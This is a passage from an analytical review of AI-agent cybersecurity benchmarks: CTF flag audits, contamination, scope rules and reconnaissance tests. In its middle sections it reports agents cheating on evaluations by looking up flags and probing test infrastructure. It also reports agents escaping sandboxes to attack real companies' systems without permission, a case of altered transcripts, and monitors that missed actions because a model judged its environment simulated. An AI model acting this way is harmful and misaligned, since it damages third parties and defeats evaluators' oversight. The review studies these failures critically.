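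Easy tasks are also hard to judge, because reading the flag may be more or less what the organiser intended. One InterCode task asks the player only to run a supplied Python file, according to the task list in Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), *Capture the Flags*. Milner and colleagues concede that on trivial challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even human reviewers can't always tell which it is.

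A simpler check apparently cannot replace this labelling. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword detector on the command that first produced the flag, and it triggered for 28.2% of the flags with an executed attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of a careful analysis in one run and simply read an exposed flag in another, depending on what came before.

### Where the steps go

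Because every step has a phase label, the audit also shows how agents spread their effort over a CTF task.

| Phase | Share of steps | Different techniques | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 52% | 71 | Probing a live service (27%) |
| Vulnerability analysis | 19% | 126 | Varies by category (18% at most) |
| Exploitation | 15% | 66 | Writing a script that solves the task (40%) |
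| Post-exploitation | Under 2% | 12 | Reading the captured flag (80%) |

More than half of the agents' steps go to reconnaissance, but step counts don't measure time or difficulty, and the agents are mostly examining a target they have been given. The high share of reconnaissance therefore may not contradict the idea that CTF tasks are all about exploitation. Agents use the widest range of techniques in vulnerability analysis. During exploitation, they mostly write and run a script in every category except web. They do very little post-exploitation, and most of it is opening the file that contains the flag, whereas a tester at that stage would assess the machine and look for ways to reach other systems.

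Milner and colleagues measure how deep a run went on a five-level scale: pre-engagement, intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and post-exploitation. The scale leaves out two of the seven PTES phases, threat modelling and reporting. Steps labelled "reporting" still appeared in 24.8% of the runs with unsupported flags and 1.8% of those with executed attacks. The figures for steps labelled as submitting a flag are almost identical (23.4% and 1.8%), so "reporting" here seems to mean submitting the flag rather than writing a report for a client.

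The proportions come from a single scaffold and might differ with another. D-CIPHER and a rival scaffold, EnIGMA, fail in different ways. In a *CTFusion* experiment (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) that also capped attempts at about $3, 58% of EnIGMA's failed attempts ran out of money, compared with 34% of D-CIPHER's. That experiment used older models, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that both the scaffold and the cap affect an audit's results.

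### Old tasks, live competitions and web search

To find out how much agents' results depend on having seen the tasks before, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions in July and August 2025, when no write-ups of the challenges existed yet. Their software, CTFusion, sits between the agents and the competition's server. It presents all the agents as one team but keeps a separate record for each, and it forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge. As a result, the agents can't see one another's solutions, and the human teams' rankings hardly change.

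GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each ran in both scaffolds, with up to three attempts per challenge. On average, these pairings of model and scaffold solved 14.4% of 180 reused tasks from NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the live challenges. All three models had training data from after the NYU competitions, held from 2017 to 2023, so contamination is a plausible cause of the gap.

Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty of the events using their weights on CTFtime, a site that ranks CTF teams. The average was 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for the older ones. They call the difficulty broadly comparable, but the live events were probably somewhat harder. The live rates also represent only nine to 17 solved challenges per pairing, out of about 176. Because each competition happens only once, they couldn't repeat the runs enough to calculate reliable error margins.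 The three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the reused tasks. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers, and read the flag from it.

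The prompt encouraged this by requiring every plan to begin with a web search and giving an example plan in which the agent researched "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues reply that human players also begin by searching, which is a fair defence of looking up techniques. Still, the result is better evidence of what an agent can find when told to search than of how often agents search unprompted.

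In a third test, which used no web search, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to rely on its own reasoning and not on any prior knowledge of the challenge. Later papers quote figures from all three tests, and these are easy to mix up.

| What Lee and colleagues changed | Before | After | What the scores cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live challenges instead of reused ones | 14.4% | 6.3% | Three models, two scaffolds |
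| Added web search | 12.59% | 24.07% | D-CIPHER only, reused tasks |
| Told the agent not to use prior knowledge | 13.6% | 9.7% | D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 and Gemini only, reused tasks |

The "before" scores differ because each is an average over different runs. The third test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available. In their survey, He and colleagues report that CTFusion detected 71 "memorization events" and that success fell 29% after these were removed. This combines two unrelated results. The 71 cases were mostly web lookups, and the 29% is the relative fall from 13.6% to 9.7% in the test without web search.

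That fall, from 49 solved challenges to 35 out of 360, is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. It could partly be chance. An instruction to rely only on reasoning might also make a model less likely to apply general security knowledge, which it would be allowed to use.

### How often agents cheat unprompted

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI in 2025 that successful cheating occurred in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis and Dawson (2026) ran 22 newer models on 23 Cybench challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs when the prompt didn't forbid it. Cheating raised some scores as much as fivefold.

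Part of the gap arises because Hamin and Edelman divide by all logs, while Kouremetis and Dawson divide only by successes. The models have also changed. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5, then among the most capable models, had successfully looked up Cybench solutions, whereas 21 of Kouremetis and Dawson's 22 models cheated. Milner and colleagues also tested recent models but found only 17 cases of recall or lookup in 1,056 flags, so the run conditions seem to matter a great deal.

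The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested on flag-based cyber tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. These attempts don't necessarily inflate AISI's published scores, because its staff read the transcripts before publishing and aren't aware of any successful cheating that they missed. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI's researchers asked about it.

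Agents cheat much less when they are told not to. In Kouremetis and Dawson's experiment, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 18.6% with a standard warning and 8.5% with a severe one, and the agents solved at least as many challenges with a warning as without one. But eight models still got flags by cheating under the severe warning, and agents turned from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. An evaluator who wants to certify a score therefore also needs to isolate the environment and check the logs.

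### What live tasks and trace audits can fix

Live tasks are the better safeguard against memorized flags. A model can't recall a flag that didn't exist when its developers trained it, and there should be no write-up to find during the competition. But live tasks don't prevent exposed flags, which made up 151 of the 171 unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' audit. A new challenge can have a flag in the wrong file just as easily as an old one. The protection against memorized flags also ends once the competition is over and players post their solutions.

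Trace audits catch exposed flags and lookups, but they can miss methods that a model remembers from training. If a model remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out on the target, the log shows a real exploit, and CTF-ABACUS counts the solve as genuine. The audit found few recalled flags, but training could still have raised the scores by more than those flags account for.

Another approach is to rewrite old tasks. Honarvar and colleagues took 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode that models could already solve, and generated 24 versions of each with the same weakness. Success stayed at about 90% or higher after most single changes, such as adding unused functions, even when every name in the original code was also replaced. This suggests that models weren't just recognising the text of the code. Success fell to 64.0% when several kinds of clutter were combined, and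 to between 23% and 29% when a tool scrambled the code. The drop is weak evidence that models had relied on memory, because scrambled code is also harder to understand. The method of attack is the same in every version, so a model that remembers it keeps its advantage.

Auditing also has practical limits. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues built scanners that look for leaked answers, guessable answers and other flaws, and compared them with human reviewers (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026). The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed, but they failed to detect others, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark and the model. Audits also depend on accurate transcripts. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of the environment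 for a cyber benchmark and attacked outside systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

An evaluator could combine the two methods by auditing agents' logs from a live competition. That would give much better evidence that an agent can find and exploit a weakness it hasn't seen before. It wouldn't test a wider range of work, though, because the competitions Lee and colleagues entered had the usual CTF categories, and each solved challenge still ended when the agent recovered the flag.

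## Agreeing the scope and avoiding harm to the client's systems

A penetration test and a criminal break-in can consist of the same commands. The difference is the client's permission, which a tester gets in writing before touching the client's machines. In a CTF, the organiser settles permission and everything else in the first PTES phase before the agent starts, so the agent can recover every flag without having to respect a limit.

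### The rules of engagement

The written authorisation sets out who may test, which systems they may attack and until what date. Only a system's owner can give it, so post-exploitation is limited too. A tester who finds a password for a partner firm's network can report it but can't try it, because the partner hasn't authorised the test.

The list of permitted targets usually consists of network addresses, domain names or applications, often with named exceptions. During intelligence gathering, a search for the client's systems also turns up machines that belong to other people, so the tester has to find out who owns each one before scanning it. Some of the machines the tester can reach after breaking in may also be off limits.

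Clients commonly forbid attacks that overload a service, and some forbid deceiving staff or changing live records. These bans mostly affect vulnerability analysis and exploitation. If the only way to prove a flaw is to crash the server, the tester reports the flaw as probable without exploiting it.

Restricted testing hours reduce the number of attempts a tester can make. A shop might allow active scanning only at night, when a failure would disrupt few sales, so a tester with a five-day contract has to choose which exploits are worth the time. The two sides also exchange emergency contacts. The tester calls if a service goes down or if there are signs that a real intruder has already broken in, and the client calls to ask whether the tester set off an alarm.

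The tester and the client also agree on how to handle data. To prove access to a customer database, a careful tester opens one or two records and notes how many there are in total instead of copying the whole table. The tester then encrypts the evidence and redacts personal details in the report.

In a CTF task, the agent may attack anything in the environment, and if the agent crashes the server, the organiser restarts it. Suppose two agents reach the same database. One reads the row that contains the flag, while the other copies every table, deletes the logs and leaves the server unable to restart. Both score 1. Over many tasks the reckless agent may even score higher, because checking who owns a machine or whether a probe is safe uses up steps.

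### Judging conduct with a rubric

An agent's conduct is harder to score than a captured flag because most of the rules concern what the agent does during the test. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score conduct. An agent based on GPT-4.1 tried to gain administrator control of part of a practice network of five Windows machines. A second model then searched the agent's log and marked it against a rubric that experienced testers had helped to write.

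The rubric is a tree that divides each broad requirement, such as respecting the scope document, into narrower ones, ending in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent left a particular sensitive machine alone. The questions fall into three categories: whether the agent reached its objectives, how discreetly it worked (operational security), and how thorough and adaptable it was. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and each broader requirement scores the weighted average of the items below it.

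Averaging scores across requirements works better for measuring thoroughness than for measuring whether an agent stayed in scope. If a rubric has ten equally weighted requirements and the agent meets all of them except staying off another company's servers, it scores 0.9, even though no client would accept that run. The designer can give scope a larger weight, but when the contract makes a rule absolute, it would be better to give no points to a run that breaks it.

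Caldwell and colleagues tried 13 models as judges and compared their answers with those of human experts, using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the experts, with an F1 of 0.83, while a judge that answered at random scored 0.49. Claude cost about $9 per run, and their figures imply roughly $94 for a human.

As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.86 on objectives, which make up most of the rubric, but only 0.50 on operational security. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 and 0.88 respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score but was weak on criteria that capturing a flag doesn't test. Operational security in this rubric is largely about avoiding detection, though, so these figures don't directly measure how well a judge identifies harm to a client.

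Judges had particular trouble with prohibitions, because they had to establish that something never happened. One account on the practice network was out of scope, but in some runs the agent attacked it. Several open-weight judges checked a handful of the agent's actions, found no mention of the account and passed the run, leaving more than a hundred actions unchecked. Stronger judges searched the log for the account's name. An ordinary program could do the same search for a rule this simple.

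Other errors came from the rubric's wording. The rubric forbade guessing passwords through repeated login attempts, but some judges also failed the agent for cracking stolen password hashes on its own machine, which the rule allowed. More specific wording improved the scores.

The evidence comes from three runs of one agent on one network. Caldwell and colleagues report that similarly skilled human graders never disagreed, but three runs are too few to test their agreement well. The study measures the judges and doesn't compare how different agents behave, so it leaves open whether agents that capture many flags also follow the rules.

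### A student pilot with explicit rules

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho's 2026 student project at Stanford University, compared four models as penetration-testing agents. Each spent 30 minutes on a simulated business website and 30 minutes on the simulated controls of a water-treatment plant. Ho gave them the same written rules of engagement, which named one machine as in scope, and asked for a final report.

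The pilot scored findings and harm separately. A language model matched each agent's reported findings against a list of the weaknesses present. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the system still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. A further score, 1/(1 + L), fell as the agent did more harm. L was a weighted total of events such as displaying personal records or making unsafe changes to the plant.

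| Model | Website: weaknesses found | Website: checks passed | Website: records exposed | Plant: weaknesses found | Plant: checks passed | Plant: unsafe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 65% | 4,659 | 8 of 10 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 100% | 0 | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 100% | 0 | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

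The record counts include repeated views of the same person's data. Claude Haiku is the best tester by findings alone, with 15 of 21. The operator of a real water plant would probably prefer GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's two findings to Claude Haiku's eight, given what happened to the plant. The two models that exposed no records found almost nothing, so their clean results aren't evidence of care, since an agent that did nothing would look just as safe.

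The pilot is more useful as a design than as a measurement of these models. Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking, and with one run per model and system, some of the differences could be luck. The weights are also hard to defend, because the published scores imply that exposing one record once counted about as much as one unsafe change to the plant. Runs with no listed violations scored 0.69 instead of 1, so L must include something that the results don't show.

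### When agents acted on real systems

In 2026, several agents under evaluation went beyond their exercises and acted on other people's systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All seven runs were attempts at CTF tasks from the same outside supplier. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack. A CTF normally relies on isolation to set the scope, so when the isolation failed, the agent had no written limits to follow.

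In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a website belonged to a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise network was part of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the log up to that point and asked the model who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system. It conceded every time that it did not have permission to attack one. A professional who was unsure about a target would have asked the client first.

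In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. In a real engagement, making the target unreachable would already have been an outage and a reason to call the emergency contact.

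The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although it had provided internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests what models can do under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off. According to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and states that they affected real people and organisations. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known real-world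 harm.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run unchanged, the model engaged with the real site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The model's behavior seems to have depended more on permission than on whether the target was real.

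Instructions may also become less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of the scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is worrying because testers get their rules at the start of an engagement that may last two weeks. But the replays began when the model was already heading towards harm, and it might follow a rule more reliably if it had that rule from the beginning.

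Anthropic also built simulated CTF tasks in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In all their harmful runs, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 produced text correctly identifying the environment as a simulation. Even so, a written scope wasn't enough to keep these agents within it.

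Seemingly impossible tasks also contributed to an incident that OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The benchmark had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

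An agent testing a client with good defences might find no way in. After a week of failed attempts, a professional reports that the defences held, which is useful to the client. A CTF task gives no credit for such a report, even if the task has no solution.

The attack on Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already got the correct flag by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would not have known that the agents had broken into another company.

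Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In each category, Claude went past a limit that a tester would have been expected to respect, and CTF tasks reward getting past limits.

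This evidence does not show how often misconduct would occur in real engagements. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as its four, but most showed no sign of internet access. In AISI's test, where agents had open internet access, about 8% of runs involved unsanctioned action. Both sets of agents worked without the usual safeguards.

### Disposition, product controls and the two claims

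Someone could accept all this and still argue that a capability benchmark should ignore conduct, because recklessness comes from the wrong disposition or inadequate controls, which are separate from hacking ability. Some evidence supports this. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions, which presumably taught it nothing new about security.

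The objection is mostly right about the claim that an agent can find and exploit weaknesses. Criminals don't need tools that stay within a contract's scope, and they may find ways around a developer's controls. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines its "Critical" threshold by what a model can do, such as developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and not by how the model behaves. Evaluators who remove safeguards to measure this capability are measuring the right thing, provided they can contain the agent. The model's behavior can still distort the result, because a model that refuses a task scores zero even if it could have solved it.

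The objection does not hold when the claim is that an agent can do a penetration tester's job, because the client gets the agent's skill, disposition and controls together. An agent that goes outside the agreed scope or damages the client's systems has failed at the job, whether the cause was its skill, its disposition or its controls.

Relying on product controls for good behaviour also means that this behaviour and the benchmark score may come from different systems. Anthropic found that its released models' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, would have stopped its three main incidents. The classifiers triggered near the start of each log, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, so they might well block an authorised penetration test too. A buyer needs both the score and the evidence of good behaviour from the configuration that will do the work.

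Controls can also misclassify an agent's actions. A classifier that reviews actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident but only 7% of an internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked like an ordinary CTF. Another monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. This is a good reason to use logs like those Caldwell and colleagues gave their judges, which consisted of prompts, tool calls and outputs.

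Some good conduct also takes skill. A tester has to know which probes might stop a pump and work out who owns an unfamiliar machine. Mythos 5 had some of this skill but didn't use it consistently. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from its incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. A test of isolated questions would have overestimated its judgement on a long job, so evaluators need to score conduct over whole engagements. People may also have to step in when agents work on live systems. In the trial on a university network, for example, the researchers monitored the agents in real time.

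## Reconnaissance and deciding what to attack

Once the scope is agreed, the tester has a list of permitted targets but doesn't yet know which to attack. The list may run to thousands of addresses, and often nobody knows whether any of the machines has a flaw worth exploiting. Three PTES phases deal with this problem: intelligence gathering, threat modelling and vulnerability analysis.

The tester starts with reconnaissance, which the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes as identifying machines, services and other clues before exploitation. The tester learns which addresses respond and which software versions each machine runs, then gathers possible weaknesses. Public databases list known flaws under identifiers called CVE numbers, and the tester can search them by software and version. A default password or a badly configured login page has no such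 entry, so the tester has to notice it. Finally, the tester discards any weaknesses that can't apply to the target.

The tester then has to decide which of the remaining leads to pursue first. Suppose a hospital's network has three: a well-known flaw that gives full control of a server holding only brochures, a weak password on the staff portal, and a possible flaw in the appointments database that would take two days to check. A tester using a generic severity scale would probably put the brochure server first. A tester using a threat model, which is based on what the hospital stands to lose, might put the portal first because it is quick to try and leads towards patient records. The tester also needs to decide when to give up on the database.

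A CTF task removes most of these decisions. The organiser has already chosen the target, and the task's category, such as web or cryptography, narrows the search. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt", because the benchmark points the agent at a machine known to be vulnerable. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that CTF designers intend a single route to the flag, while a real system may have no exploitable flaw. When an attack fails in a CTF, it makes sense to try something else on the same target, but on a client's network it may make more sense to leave that machine alone.

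### Scoring each decision separately

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored several of these decisions separately. They divided the work into six stages, drawing on PTES and the NIST guide, and wrote 346 tasks across 12 scenarios. Each scenario is a vulnerable website based on a real incident from the past decade, with a known sequence of steps that ends in control of the server. Two certified testers designed the websites. Three experts then attacked them independently, and a panel of five retested their solutions and merged them into a reference answer for each stage.

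Each of the nine models got the experts' answer to the previous stage before it started the next one, so an early mistake didn't lower its later scores.

| Stage | What the model does | Measure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Nothing: fixed tools do it | Not scored | None |
| Weakness gathering | Plans searches for weaknesses the target may have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
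| Weakness filtering | Removes those whose conditions the target doesn't meet | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Rates each weakness from 0 to 4 as the next thing to exploit | Agreement with the experts' ratings | 0.25 |
| Exploit generation | Writes a script or command for a given weakness | Share that have the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Repairs a script or command that doesn't run | Share that run within five tries | 0.60 |

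The overlap measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Suppose the experts list weaknesses A, B, C and D, and the model lists C, D, E, F and G. They share two items out of seven, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Two of the model's five items are right, a precision of 0.40, and it found two of the experts' four, a recall of 0.50. These figures are close to the actual averages for weakness gathering, which were a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.45. A tester who relied on such a list would miss about half the weaknesses and waste time on several that aren't there. Jaccard similarity counts every weakness equally, so missing the one that gives access to the server lowers the score no more than missing a trivial one.

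The measure for attack decisions is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compute a rank correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', where 1 means the same order. They then multiply it by the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the two sets of top-rated weaknesses. In one scenario, Qwen-Plus ordered the weaknesses almost exactly as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.976. But the experts gave three weaknesses the top rating and the model gave it to only one of those three, so the overlap was 1/3 and the final score was 0.325.

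That seems harsh, because an attacker tries one weakness at a time, and the one Qwen-Plus ranked first was among the experts' favourites. So an average of 0.25 doesn't mean the models would have chosen a good next step only a quarter of the time.

The last two stages also measure different things, although both involve exploits. On average, 69% of the generated exploits ran, but only 26% had the intended effect. In the revision stage, the repaired code only has to run, which helps explain that stage's higher score. Another table in the same paper puts the revision average at 0.62. The study capped Claude 3.7's replies at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some scripts and lowered its results for reasons unrelated to security. Its short commands ran more often than any other model's, but half of its longer Python scripts failed to run, the worst result of the nine models.

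### Why the models chose badly

Models were much better at finding weaknesses with a CVE number than those without one. On average they identified only 17% of the weaknesses without a number, which people mostly describe in blog posts and forums, in no standard form. Models also looked for flaws in the wrong software. One website ran a reporting application, JimuReport, on a common framework, SpringBoot. Most models looked up flaws in SpringBoot and missed well-documented ones in JimuReport.

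About half the filtering errors came from version numbers. Models wrongly placed version 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written with mathematical symbols, but got it right when the range was written in words. This looks more like a fault that a short program or a newer model could fix than a lack of judgement about targets.

The errors in attack decisions seem more fundamental. Models tended to assess each weakness by itself and overlook which steps had to come first. In one scenario, GPT-4o ignored the need to log in as an administrator before exploiting the flaw that gave control of the server. Ranking weaknesses by their standard severity scores, with no information about the target, did about as well as the average model (0.245).

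Yang and colleagues then raised the models' average from 0.25 to 0.31 by prompting them to reason step by step, and to 0.50 by giving them the correct goal for each step, such as logging in as an administrator. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what to aim for next. A guided CTF breaks the task into questions, so the agent has less of this to work out itself.

PentestEval tested how much the early stages matter to a whole attack by running complete systems on all 12 scenarios, three times each. Every system that used a language model used GPT-4o. One of these was a simple pipeline that goes through the PentestEval stages in order, and the researchers replaced its early outputs with the experts' answers, one stage after another.

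| System | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nuclei, a scanner with fixed templates and no language model | 11% |
| PentestAgent, autonomous | 3% |
| VulnBot, autonomous | 6% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% |
| PentestGPT, with human experts carrying out its suggestions | 39% |
| Simple pipeline | 31% |
| Pipeline with the experts' list of weaknesses | 50% |
| Pipeline with the experts' filtering as well | 53% |
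| Pipeline with the experts' attack decisions as well | 67% |

The fixed tools gave all the systems the same starting profile of the target. The experts' list of weaknesses produced a larger gain than their attack decisions, 19 percentage points against 14, although Yang and colleagues emphasise attack decisions as a major bottleneck. The three-point gain from filtering is one run out of 36. These sizes are approximate, because the paper's counts of fully and partly solved scenarios imply success rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72% for the last three rows. By either measure, better choices before the attack roughly doubled the success rate. Even with the experts making those choices, around a third of the runs failed because the exploits didn't work.

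These results cover only part of reconnaissance. Port scanners, web crawlers and similar programs collected the information, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model explores a system. The model never chooses between machines because each scenario starts from one web address. The attack ends once the model controls the server, before post-exploitation or a report.

Threat modelling is also missing. The experts rated which weakness was most likely to advance the attack, with no description of a client or what it could lose. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement), so automatic scoring is practical for that question. Testers would probably agree less about whether a hospital should worry more about its patient records or its appointment system, so a benchmark for threat modelling would have to accept several answers.

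The scores are also dated, since the nine models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to one from August 2025. Current models may have overcome many of these faults, but a CTF score wouldn't show whether they had, because the organiser makes most of these choices.

### Starting from a range of addresses

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TermiBench, a benchmark that gives the agent only a range of network addresses. The agent has to find the target machine, work out which service is vulnerable and obtain a shell (an interactive command line) on the machine. TermiBench has 510 machines, built from 30 known flaws in 25 programs. Each machine runs one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones, such as a database or mail server.

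The researchers tested agents on 230 of these machines and on all 33 targets in AutoPenBench, which they treat as CTF-style. Each agent had five attempts at a target, and one success was enough. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model:

| Agent | AutoPenBench: flags | TermiBench: shells |
|---|---|---|
| VulnBot | 9 of 33 (27%) | 15 of 230 (7%) |
| PentestGPT, automated | 4 of 33 (12%) | 0 of 230 |
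| TermiAgent, the researchers' own | 15 of 33 (45%) | 128 of 230 (56%) |

Mai and colleagues conclude that CTF-style benchmarks overestimate how agents perform in realistic conditions. The results for VulnBot and PentestGPT are consistent with this, but the harmless services can't be the main reason, because VulnBot took control of only two of the 30 machines that had none. TermiBench also has different flaws and a different goal, and gives agents less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to choose a target.

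TermiAgent did better on TermiBench, the supposedly harder benchmark, than on AutoPenBench. It comes with a large library of ready-to-run exploits for known flaws, and every TermiBench machine has a known flaw. AutoPenBench includes cryptography tasks, where such a library is little use, and TermiAgent solved none of them. The three agents rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but applying a fixed reduction to their AutoPenBench success rates would not predict their TermiBench rates.

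TermiAgent also did not consistently do worse as the number of services grew. With DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded on 57% of the machines with one service and 48% of those with eight. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, its success rate rose from 40% to 72%. Chance in which machines the researchers sampled may explain part of that rise, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding a few harmless services makes agents in general fail.

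The way TermiAgent stores its discoveries may explain this. It keeps them in a tree that branches from each machine to its services and then to possible exploits, and it shows the model only the branch in use. When the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the whole tree instead, the number of machines it could take over fell from 118 to 39. Removing the library of packaged exploits lowered the number only to 83. So on these machines, keeping track of what it had found helped the agent more than having extra exploits.

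### Taking the hints away

Another experiment by Mai and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because the targets stay the same. AutoPenBench's instructions often contain hints. In one task, they include a working login, the flag's location and the tool to use. The researchers cut every instruction down to the address range and the goal of getting the flag.

| Agent and model | With hints | Without hints |
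|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 |

Across the four pairings, the number of solved targets fell from 46 to 23. This is good evidence that a task's wording can account for much of a score. It's weaker evidence about reconnaissance, because a login helps with breaking in as well as with deciding where to look. Researchers also varied the hints in the trial on a live university network.

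CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, tests agents both with and without a description of the flaw. The description made little difference. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original success rates, from March 2025, as 8.0% and 10.0% without the description, on two measures, and 7.0% and 12.5% with it. Even when the agents knew what the flaw was, they failed about nine times in ten, so exploitation was probably holding them back, and better reconnaissance could hardly have raised the score.

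Liu and colleagues tested agents on single vulnerable machines and on groups of machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of their seven models, scored 0.41 on single machines and 0.26 on groups. The other models that scored at all on the groups also did worse there, although they were allowed nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attribute the drop to harmless machines mixed in with vulnerable ones. Their main example is a flaw that several models exploited on its own but none exploited within a group. But the paper defines that kind of group as containing only vulnerable machines, so the example shows that agents struggled with several machines at once, not that harmless ones distracted them.

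Even the more realistic benchmarks keep part of the assumption that targets are vulnerable. Every TermiBench machine has exactly one vulnerable service, so an agent is never wrong to keep trying.

### Whether CTF runs already test reconnaissance

There is a reasonable case that CTF tasks test reconnaissance and the choice of what to attack. According to He and colleagues, CTF agents guess the type of flaw, run security tools against the target and use the results to decide what to try next. An agent that does this well on a practice website should be able to do it on a client's.

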